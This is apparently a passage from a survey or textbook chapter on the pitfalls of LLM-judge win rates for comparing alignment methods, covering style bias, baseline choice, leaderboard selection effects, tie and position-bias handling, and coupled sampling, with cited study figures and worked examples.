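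Ties partly explain the large gaps on MT-Bench. The ratings there were whole numbers, so two answers often got the same rating, which counted as an error whenever people had preferred one of them. On RewardBench, Jeong and colleagues used a finer score, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probability, and comparing still beat rating by roughly 4 to 12 points.

The judges often chose an answer after identifying its flaw. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. Of these, 64 correctly described what was wrong with the weaker answer.

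One remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two with both analyses in view. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, accuracy changed little for those two judges and fell by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The method needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, but evaluators can save the analyses and reuse them in later comparisons.

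### How a judge can be both consistent and biased

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that comparisons were more reliable than any of the pointwise protocols it measured, although showing one system's answers first too often would add a bias larger than the typical effect under study. This finding and the results above can both be true, because reliability here means that a judge repeats its verdicts, and a biased judge can repeat the same mistake.

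A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes this concrete. Suppose that one answer is better and the other has a more impressive style, and that the judge chooses the better one with probability

p = σ(a · quality gap − b · style gap)

Let a be how strongly the judge responds to quality, and b how strongly it responds to style. Suppose the judge is more sensitive to every difference when it sees both answers (a = 2, b = 4) than when it marks them separately (a = 1, b = 0.5). Suppose also that the quality gap is 1 and the style gap is either 0 or 1. The chance that two runs agree is p² + (1 − p)².

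| Pair | Procedure | Chance of choosing the better answer | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style | Comparing | 88% | 79% |
| Same style | Marking | 73% | 61% |
| Worse answer has the more impressive style | Comparing | 12% | 79% |
| Worse answer has the more impressive style | Marking | 62% | 53% |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Jeong and colleagues found. Comparing is more accurate than rating on ordinary pairs and less accurate on deceptive ones. It is more repeatable on both, so someone who checked only repeatability would always choose it. Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons would raise the error rate on deceptive pairs from 88% to nearly 100%.

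Testing on more prompts doesn't remove a judge's bias. If two models are equally good but the judge's preference for confident answers gives one of them a 58% win rate, the 95% confidence interval from 600 prompts is about ±4 points around 58%. With 9,600 prompts, the interval narrows to about ±1 point and still excludes the correct value of 50%.

The bias would mostly cancel if each model had the more impressive style on half the prompts. Comparisons of alignment methods are unlikely to be that balanced, because training can make a model wordier or more confident on nearly every prompt. Statistical corrections for length don't remove the effect of tone.

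Researchers have also tried to make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes part of judges' inconsistency to criteria that shift from one pair of answers to the next, and reports that an explicit rubric reduces the problem. *FairJudge* describes training a judge with rewards for giving marks and comparisons that agree. This training can remove contradictions between marks and comparisons, but it would also reward a judge that favours confident answers in both, so the judge's verdicts still need checking against known answers.

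### Win rates against measured knowledge and safety

If judges reward style, a model's win rate could rise while its answers become less accurate or less safe. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) investigated this with Arena-Hard in *Style Outweighs Substance*.

The paper first compares published scores for eight leading models. Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only 0.51 with those of LiveBench and 0.40 with those of HELM, which are both collections of tests with known answers. According to the paper's abstract, judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The correlations with LiveBench and HELM are weak but positive, and with only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena's human votes also had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with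 the two collections, so Arena-Hard's use of a language-model judge can't fully explain the disagreement.

Feuer and colleagues next asked judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness, averaged over four judges. The high correlation for style doesn't prove that style caused the overall verdict, because each judge gave all six verdicts together and may have repeated its overall preference under "style".

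Changing the answers directly is a better test. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best-performing model, made one kind of change at a time to all of them, and measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

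The changes differ in size. Sarcasm affects every sentence, an error may affect only one, and compression may have removed helpful explanation. Even so, a 13% penalty is small for a factual error, because one wrong fact can make an answer useless or harmful.

The last part of the study is the most relevant to comparing alignment methods. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which separately scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They evaluated versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on one of three public datasets, before and after DPO.

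| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score in all three cases and lowered world knowledge by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved by 5 points for Magpie and by less than 1 point for the others, so DPO brought at least one substantial benefit besides a higher win rate.

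The difference between recipes is larger. Magpie with DPO scored 40.8 on Arena-Hard and Tulu with DPO scored 12.4, but the Tulu model was better on all three absolute metrics.

These results undermine the use of a higher win rate as evidence that a method makes a model more accurate or less harmful. Accuracy and harm need to be tested separately. The results don't prove that Arena-Hard's judge was wrong, because users may reasonably care about clarity, which the absolute metrics leave out. Feuer and colleagues also use world knowledge as a measure of honesty, which is crude because a model that knows less can still admit what it doesn't know.

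### Newer judges

Evidence about more recent judges is less direct. Feuer and colleagues used judges from 2023 and 2024, and Arena-Hard has changed since then. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes a framework for reproducing this kind of benchmark, lists a second version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, and a statistical control for length and Markdown formatting. The control should reduce the reward for long, heavily formatted answers, but it doesn't adjust for a confident or flattering tone.

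It is also unclear from the older results whether stronger judges will narrow the gap between procedures. The gap nearly disappeared with GPT-4o in Jeong and colleagues' test but stayed wide with the larger Llama and Qwen judges in Tripathi and colleagues' test.

More recently, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on safety in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, some general-purpose and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they mostly kept to their original assessments when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. An evaluator who replaces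 a win rate with a judge's safety score will still miss bad financial advice if the judge can't recognise it.

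## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Many papers rank methods by their win rates against a shared baseline instead of comparing the methods with each other directly. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, this ranking can be the reverse of what a direct comparison would show.

Suppose methods A and B both start from the same model, S, and the test prompts fall into three equal groups: coding, arithmetic and poetry. On coding and arithmetic, A's answers are best, B's are second and S's are worst. On poetry, B's are best, S's are second and A's are worst. The table shows each model's win rate against each possible baseline, with 50% for a model against itself.

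| Baseline | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| A | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| B | 67% | 50% | 0% |

When S is the baseline, method B looks much better than A, with a win rate of 100% to A's 67%. But A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts. When A is the baseline, B and S appear equally good, although B beats S on every prompt.

All of these win rates are correct. B improved the starting model on all three groups, while A improved it more on two and made it worse on the third, poetry. Someone who can't accept worse poetry has a good reason to choose B. But the first row alone doesn't show which method would win a direct comparison.

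Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of baseline couldn't change the order, because two models' results against S would determine their results against each other. For example, if one model beats a second 60% of the time and the second beats a third 70% of the time, the first would beat the third about 78% of the time. In the three-group example, A beats S two-thirds of the time and B always beats S. Bradley–Terry would therefore predict that B always beats A, but B actually loses to A two-thirds of the time.

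### Cycles in judges' preferences

The judge in this example is consistent on every prompt. A real judge might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a preference cycle. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on AlpacaEval. The judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared answers from three models at a time. They judged each pair four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results, counting an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

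GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of how similar the models were.

Most of these cases were not cycles. The definition also covers prompts on which A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A perfectly consistent judge can produce this pattern. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 54% of the time. With the researchers' cut-offs, these rates become two ties and a win, which counts as an inconsistency.

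When Xu and colleagues removed the tie rule, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of cycles fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%, or 2 to 23 of the 805 prompts. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts. For 22 of the 23 cycles, swapping the order of the answers also changed the judge's preference for at least one pair. Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47.

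These few cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over prompts. Among 20 models, they never found one that beat a second, which beat a third, which beat the first. One cycle appeared when they kept only a single judgement per pair, with the answers in random order. The results still departed from the Bradley–Terry model in smaller ways. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4 Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%.

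The baseline still affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inconsistent preferences. But strict cycles were rare with this judge, and the three-group example shows that rankings can change without them. Much of the reordering may come from differences in what the models are good at and from noise between closely matched models. Exact position is also a strict measure, because two neighbours that swap places count as two changes.

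Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model converts the results into scores. They measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 82.1% for AlpacaEval with its adjustment for answer length, and 86.3% for the round-robin with the same adjustment. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the round-robin reduced the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena from about 17 to 13. This gain is modest, given that the length adjustment alone had raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 63.2% to 82.1%.

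A full round-robin of 20 models needs 190 matches, compared with 19 against a fixed baseline, so Xu and colleagues also tested a tournament that needs fewer. It matches a new model with a random opponent first, then repeatedly with the remaining opponent whose current score is closest to its own. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes about five matches per new model, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

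### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

Suppose method B leads method A by 1 unit of hidden score, enough to win 73% of direct comparisons. Against a baseline 3 units below A, A wins 95.3% of comparisons and B wins 98.2%. Against a baseline 3 units above B, A wins 1.8% and B wins 4.7%. In both cases, the win rates differ by less than three percentage points. This compression near 0% and 100% is called saturation. With a baseline halfway between the two methods, A wins 38% and B wins 62%.

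AlpacaEval originally used text-davinci-003 as its baseline, the same OpenAI model that Bansal and colleagues used, and later switched to the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives five models' scores against GPT-4 Turbo, taken by Xu and colleagues from the public leaderboard. The last column gives estimates of their scores against the old baseline, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model under the illustrative assumption that text-davinci-003 would win 5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

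| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Illustrative win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-Large-Preview | 57.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-0314 | 22.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.7% | 76.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.8% | 53.9% |

On these assumptions, GPT-4-0314 scores 84% against the old baseline and 22% against the stronger one, with the same answers. The stronger baseline widens the gap between the top two models from 1.1 points to 6.2, but narrows the gap between the bottom two from 22.7 points to 8.9, so the old baseline would be better for comparing small, weak models.

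Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the baseline's strength matters. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's comparisons to get a full ranking, then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one.

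With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. Its correlation of 0.957 means that about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a correlation of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in a different order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad. The other judges and AlpacaEval's prompts produced a similar pattern.

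o3 is a less informative baseline than o3 Mini because its results are saturated. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose gives little evidence about which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often two models received different verdicts against the same baseline on the same prompt. The judges could record clear or slight wins and losses, so even two losing models could receive different verdicts. Verdicts differed 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. An evaluator who chose o3 instead of o3 Mini would need about a third more prompts to collect the same number of differing verdicts.

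Adding prompts may not make up for a poor baseline. With more prompts, the average baseline's ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, and at about 600 prompts it agreed nearly as well as the full round-robin ranking did. The ranking that used o3 as the baseline still agreed much less.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of baselines, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Still, researchers often justify their choice of judge at length but simply accept a benchmark's default baseline.

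For a leaderboard, the paper recommends using a mid-ranked model as the baseline and replacing it as the models improve. Evaluators can check a candidate baseline with a small sample. With at least three models and only ten prompts, estimates of each baseline's informativeness had a correlation above 0.86 with the results from the full set.

A paper comparing two or three methods may not need an outside baseline. Comparing three methods with one another takes three judgements per prompt, the same number as comparing each with a fourth model, and it directly measures which of the three the judges prefer.

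### The starting model as the baseline

Alignment papers often use their own starting model as the baseline. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) do this in *MixDPO* to isolate the effect of preference training. Their method modifies DPO, which treats every labelled preference as equally strong, by letting the strength vary between examples and learning its distribution from the data. They tested two versions, each named after the distribution it uses, LogNormal or Gamma.

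The experiments began with two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and three preference datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, the baseline was a model with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset but no preference training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to 425 test prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates against the corresponding baseline.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO (LogNormal) | MixDPO (Gamma) |
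|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.09% | 59.61% | 62.29% |
| PRISM | Llama | 64.96% | 67.56% | 67.88% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.85% | 41.18% | 47.64% |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.69% | 70.75% | 67.53% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia | 69.29% | 71.65% | 58.24% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama | 71.58% | 73.82% | 54.85% |

With this baseline, a 50% win rate means the judge saw no net improvement from preference training. For Pythia on Community Alignment, all three methods fall below 50%, so the judge more often preferred the answers Pythia gave before any preference training. The Gamma version scored almost 12 points more than DPO, and comparing only those two methods would have made it look like a success.

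The same choice prevents comparisons between rows. DPO's win rate on Community Alignment is 70.69% for Llama and 35.85% for Pythia, but this doesn't show that the tuned Llama writes better answers than the tuned Pythia, because the two were compared against different baselines. Likewise, the difference between a 70% win rate in one paper and 60% in another could reflect a better method or a starting model that was easier to improve. A team that does its supervised fine-tuning badly leaves more room for improvement in the next stage and can report a higher win rate for it.

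Comparisons within a row are fairer because the opponent is the same, but they are indirect. On PRISM with Pythia, the Gamma version scored 62.29% and DPO scored 51.09%, which suggests that the Gamma version is better, but it could still lose a direct comparison, as with A and B in the three-group example. Imai and colleagues already had both sets of answers, so they could have checked this with one more round of judging.

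### Pooling many opponents into a rating

A rating based on many opponents avoids some of these problems. Two models can receive comparable scores without being compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. Most models will also be compared with some opponents of similar strength, so saturation is less of a problem. One unusual opponent can't determine the result by itself.

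The rating still depends on which opponents are in the pool. If A, B and S from the three-group example play a round-robin, A and B each get 1.33 wins from two matches, counting a 67% win rate as 0.67 of a win. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives A and B equal scores, and predicts that each beats the other half the time and beats S 83% of the time. The actual win rates are 67% for A against B, 67% for A against S, and 100% for B against S. Adding an exact copy of S to the pool puts B ahead, and adding a copy of B instead puts A ahead, although A and B themselves haven't changed.

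Who decides which models enter the pool, and how often they are compared, can therefore matter a great deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The most serious finding by Singh and colleagues is that some companies could privately test several versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that did this from January to March 2025, the months they monitored.

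Choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky versions as well as good ones. To measure the luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margins of error of about 20 points, so it is consistent with ordinary noise. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. This corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against an equally good model, a small advantage but enough to change places in a crowded ranking.

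The versions that companies test differ, so there is more to gain from testing several. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Because these figures are inconsistent, the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

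Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the prompts they receive. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company with more Arena data can therefore climb the ranking partly by training its models on the kinds of prompts Arena visitors write.

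The site officially listed only 47 of the 243 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of those removed without notice. Removing models can break the chains of comparisons that a Bradley–Terry fit relies on.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators wrote that any provider may test several versions, and that the bias from selecting the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. They promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company tests more than 10 versions in parallel, to label the released model's score provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes. The Decoder reports that they dispute that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage, and that they found other factual errors in the paper.

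New votes reduce the error due to luck. If half of a model's votes date from after its release, an error of 21 points shrinks to about 10, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. But the company still benefits from having found the version that Arena visitors like best, and from the data it collected while searching. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that the operators' first reply didn't address the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well a company's other attempts had done. Without them, a reader who sees a score of 1,300 can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27.

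### Professionals as the baseline

A win rate is more informative when readers already know something about the baseline. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experienced professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The finished work may be legal documents, spreadsheets, slides or engineering designs, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

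The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation received the request and the background files, and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task for each model.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons, so the experts preferred the professional slightly more than half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also describe models as matching or beating professionals on "just over half the tasks", but they don't explain the difference. They report that win rates rose from 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 39.0% for its GPT-5.

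Readers can infer much more about the quality of the work from a 47.6% result against professionals than from the same figure against an unfamiliar model, because they have some idea of what a lawyer or an engineer with 14 years' experience can produce. The figure still doesn't measure quality directly, since the professional's work may also have faults, as most of the human-written summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study did.

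A tie means that one expert found the model's work about as good as one professional's on that task. Two experts reached the same verdict only 71% of the time. They may also have recognised some models despite the missing labels, since Grok's work occasionally included its name.

A high win rate against professionals on GDPval doesn't show that the model could do their jobs. GDPval's requests explain exactly what to produce and provide the necessary files, and the model answers once, without asking questions. In an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, which left the model to work out where to find information and how to present it. The tasks also exclude physical work, communication with other people and most knowledge that professionals never write down.

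A model can match professionals half the time and still make more dangerous mistakes than they do. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to grade the cases in which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% of the losing work was bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that up to about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. The paper doesn't give the same figure for the professionals, so readers can't tell whether 2% is unusually high.

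Patwardhan and colleagues present the win rate as a measure with no upper limit, because once models start to beat the professionals, a stronger model could replace them as the baseline. This would prevent saturation, but the result would be harder to interpret without the comparison to professionals.

Some 2026 results already have this drawback. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* takes GDPval's public tasks, gives the models web browsing and a computer to work on, and calculates Elo ratings from blind comparisons of their outputs. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first, with a rating of 1,890. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, was about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's second version. On the usual Elo scale, Astra should win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. An employer can't tell from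 these ratings how often a professional's work would have been better.

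## How ties, answer order and length change the percentage

Two teams can compare the same models on the same prompts with the same judge and still publish different win rates. One may count ties as half a win while the other leaves them out, or only one may adjust for answer length. These choices can move the win rate by tens of percentage points and sometimes change which method appears better.

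### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose a model has 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses against its baseline over 100 prompts. Its win rate is 30% if only wins count, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 60% (30 out of 50) if ties are dropped, and 80% if ties count as wins.

Each of the four rules appears in recent work. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) counts only wins. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a win and calls the result an adjusted win rate. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) leaves ties out. GDPval counts ties with professionals as successes in its headline figures.

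The rule for ties determines what evenly matched models score. If ties count as half a win, or if the evaluator drops them, two evenly matched models each score 50%. If only wins count and half the comparisons are ties, they each score 25%, so a model with 30% is ahead.

The rule can even change the order of two methods with the same baseline.

| Rule | Method A (30 wins, 50 ties, 20 losses) | Method B (56 wins, 4 ties, 40 losses) |
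|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 30% | 56% |
| Ties count half | 55% | 58% |
| Ties dropped | 60% | 58.3% |
| Ties count as successes | 80% | 60% |

Method B leads when a tie counts for nothing or for half a win. Method A leads when the evaluator drops ties or treats them as successes. To see why, let w, l and t be the shares of wins, losses and ties. Then

win rate with ties as half = 1/2 + (w − l) / 2

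win rate with ties dropped = 1/2 + (w − l) / (2(1 − t))

Dropping ties moves the win rate further from 50%, and the more ties there are, the further it moves. Half of Method A's comparisons were ties, so dropping them raises its win rate from 55% to 60%, while Method B's barely changes.

A reader can't convert one kind of win rate into another without knowing how many ties there were. Jindal and colleagues align a diffusion language model and report an adjusted win rate, which counts each tie as half a win. On one of their test sets, the tuned model scores 65.9% against the starting model. That could mean 65.9% wins and no ties, or 31.8% wins, 68.2% ties and no losses. With ties dropped, the win rate would be 65.9% in the first case and 100% in the second.

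Some evaluators prevent ties by making the judge choose. But the judge still can't separate some answers, and its choices between them may be close to random. Krishnan and colleagues used forced choices to compare three versions of a model on each prompt. The three verdicts formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) on 13% to 25% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Random choices would produce cycles on 25%.

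### When swapping the answers changes the verdict

Judges sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. If the new method's answer always comes first, any preference for the first answer raises its win rate. Evaluators therefore often have each pair judged twice, in both orders, and must decide how to handle pairs where the two verdicts differ.

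If swapping the answer order changes the verdict, evaluators can average the two verdicts, call the pair a tie, or discard it. The table applies each treatment to 100 invented pairs, with a judge that may also declare ties. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| The model's two verdicts | Pairs | Credit if averaged | Credit if called a tie | Credit if discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
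| Win, tie | 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Left out |
| Win, loss | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Left out |
| Loss, loss | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Win rate** | **100** | **65%** | **60%** | **66.7%** |

If the judge had to pick a winner every time, averaging would give the same result as calling inconsistent pairs ties and counting each tie as half a win. The two methods differ here because 20 pairs have one win and one tie. Calling inconsistent pairs ties and counting only wins would give 40%.

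Jindal and colleagues award a win only if the judge prefers the same model in both answer orders, and count everything else as a tie. They also combined two judges by requiring both to prefer the same model in both orders, which they describe as a majority vote although it requires unanimity. The adjusted win rate was 65.9% with one judge, 63.8% with the other and 63.1% with the two combined. Each extra condition turns some wins and losses into ties, which usually pulls the result towards 50%.

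The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the effect of averaging win rates over both answer orders. Suppose a model leads its baseline by 1 unit of hidden score on every prompt, so an unbiased judge would prefer it 73% of the time. If appearing first adds 2 units, the model wins 95% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which correctly puts the model ahead but understates its lead.

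Discarding has the opposite effect. If the two verdicts are independent, the model wins in both orders on 25.6% of prompts and loses in both on 3.5%. It therefore wins 88% of the pairs that remain. In general, if g is the lead and p is the advantage of appearing first, the odds among the consistent pairs are

e^(g + p) × e^(g − p) = e^(2g)

If we discard pairs where the judge's preference changes with answer order, the odds of winning among the remaining pairs are the square of the unbiased odds, whatever the size of the position effect. Discarding these pairs therefore removes the position effect but exaggerates the lead, even when the judge has no position bias. The resulting win rate covers only the pairs that the judge found easiest to separate.

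Repeating the comparison doesn't necessarily cancel position bias. Krishnan and colleagues collect three verdicts for each pair, changing the order between passes, and record the majority choice. Two answers have only two orders, so at least one order must appear twice. If the judge always chose the first answer, the model that came first twice would win by two votes to one. The bias cancels over the whole prompt set only if each model gets the extra turn in first place about equally often.

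Scoring one answer at a time removes the order of the answers, but the judge's instructions still list the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges that picked a score from a list of descriptions. With five scores, they used ten orderings of the list, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would have picked each position 20% of the time.

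On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, 27.8% of the time against 16.8% for the last, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Changing the order of the options changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Each prompt had four candidate answers, and small shifts can easily reorder answers with similar scores, so these figures don't mean the judges' scores were mostly arbitrary.

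Averaging over several answer orders helped the most biased judges agree better with people. Random orders worked about as well as a balanced set. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave.

### Missing verdicts

A judge may refuse to answer or write a reply that the evaluator's software can't extract a verdict from. Dropping these comparisons can bias the win rate, because they often aren't a random sample.

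Krishnan and colleagues tested a way of steering a model without training it. Another language model turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions, which the original model receives with every prompt. The researchers compared this method with DPO trained on up to 1,000 pairs, and used 100 test prompts for most datasets.

On one dataset of psychotherapy conversations, PsyCoPref, the judge, GLM-5.1, returned no usable verdict for about 70% of the pairs, perhaps because the content was sensitive. The written instructions beat DPO in 71% of the remaining comparisons (95% interval 53% to 84%), which matches 22 wins in 31 comparisons.

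The interval accounts for the uncertainty from having only 31 verdicts, but not for the possibility that the 69 missing comparisons would have gone differently. The written instructions' win rate over all 100 prompts would be 22% if DPO had won all the missing comparisons, 91% if it had lost them all, and 56.5% if they had all been ties.

Neither extreme is likely, but the missing conversations may well differ from the rest. If GLM-5.1 refused to judge the most distressing ones, the 71% applies to the milder conversations, while a developer of a therapy assistant may care most about the distressing ones. Krishnan and colleagues therefore call the PsyCoPref results suggestive. They also describe GPT-5.5 as a backup judge for this dataset, but their published win rates use only GLM-5.1's verdicts.

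### Randomness in the answers

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, because each token is drawn at random according to probabilities the model calculates. The same model can answer a question well once and badly the next time, so when each model writes only one answer per prompt, some wins are due to chance.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues propose coupled token generation, which gives the models the same random numbers. At each step, the software draws a random number g_i for each token i, from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses

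the token with the largest value of log p_i + g_i

where p_i is the probability that the model assigns to the token. This is a standard way of drawing tokens with the right probabilities. If two models assign the same probabilities and receive the same random numbers, they choose the same token. If their probabilities are only slightly different, they usually still agree.

Coupling doesn't change how often each model writes each possible answer. It changes only which pairs of answers the judge compares. It takes no extra computation, since the evaluator runs both models with the same random seed, but it requires access to their token probabilities and, in its basic form, a shared vocabulary. Versions of one starting model usually share a vocabulary, so coupling suits many comparisons of alignment methods.

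Coupling doesn't change the expected difference between two models' accuracies, but it makes the estimate less noisy if the models tend to be right or wrong together. With coupling, it took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between two small Llama models on computer science questions to within about 3.4 percentage points. The reduction reached 75% for some very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones.

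Coupling two models' random numbers can change the win rate itself. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer. Model A gives the good answer 50% of the time, and model B gives it 40% of the time. With separate random numbers, A wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of comparisons, loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and ties the other 50%. With shared random numbers, A gives the good answer whenever B does, so A wins 10%, ties 90% and never loses.

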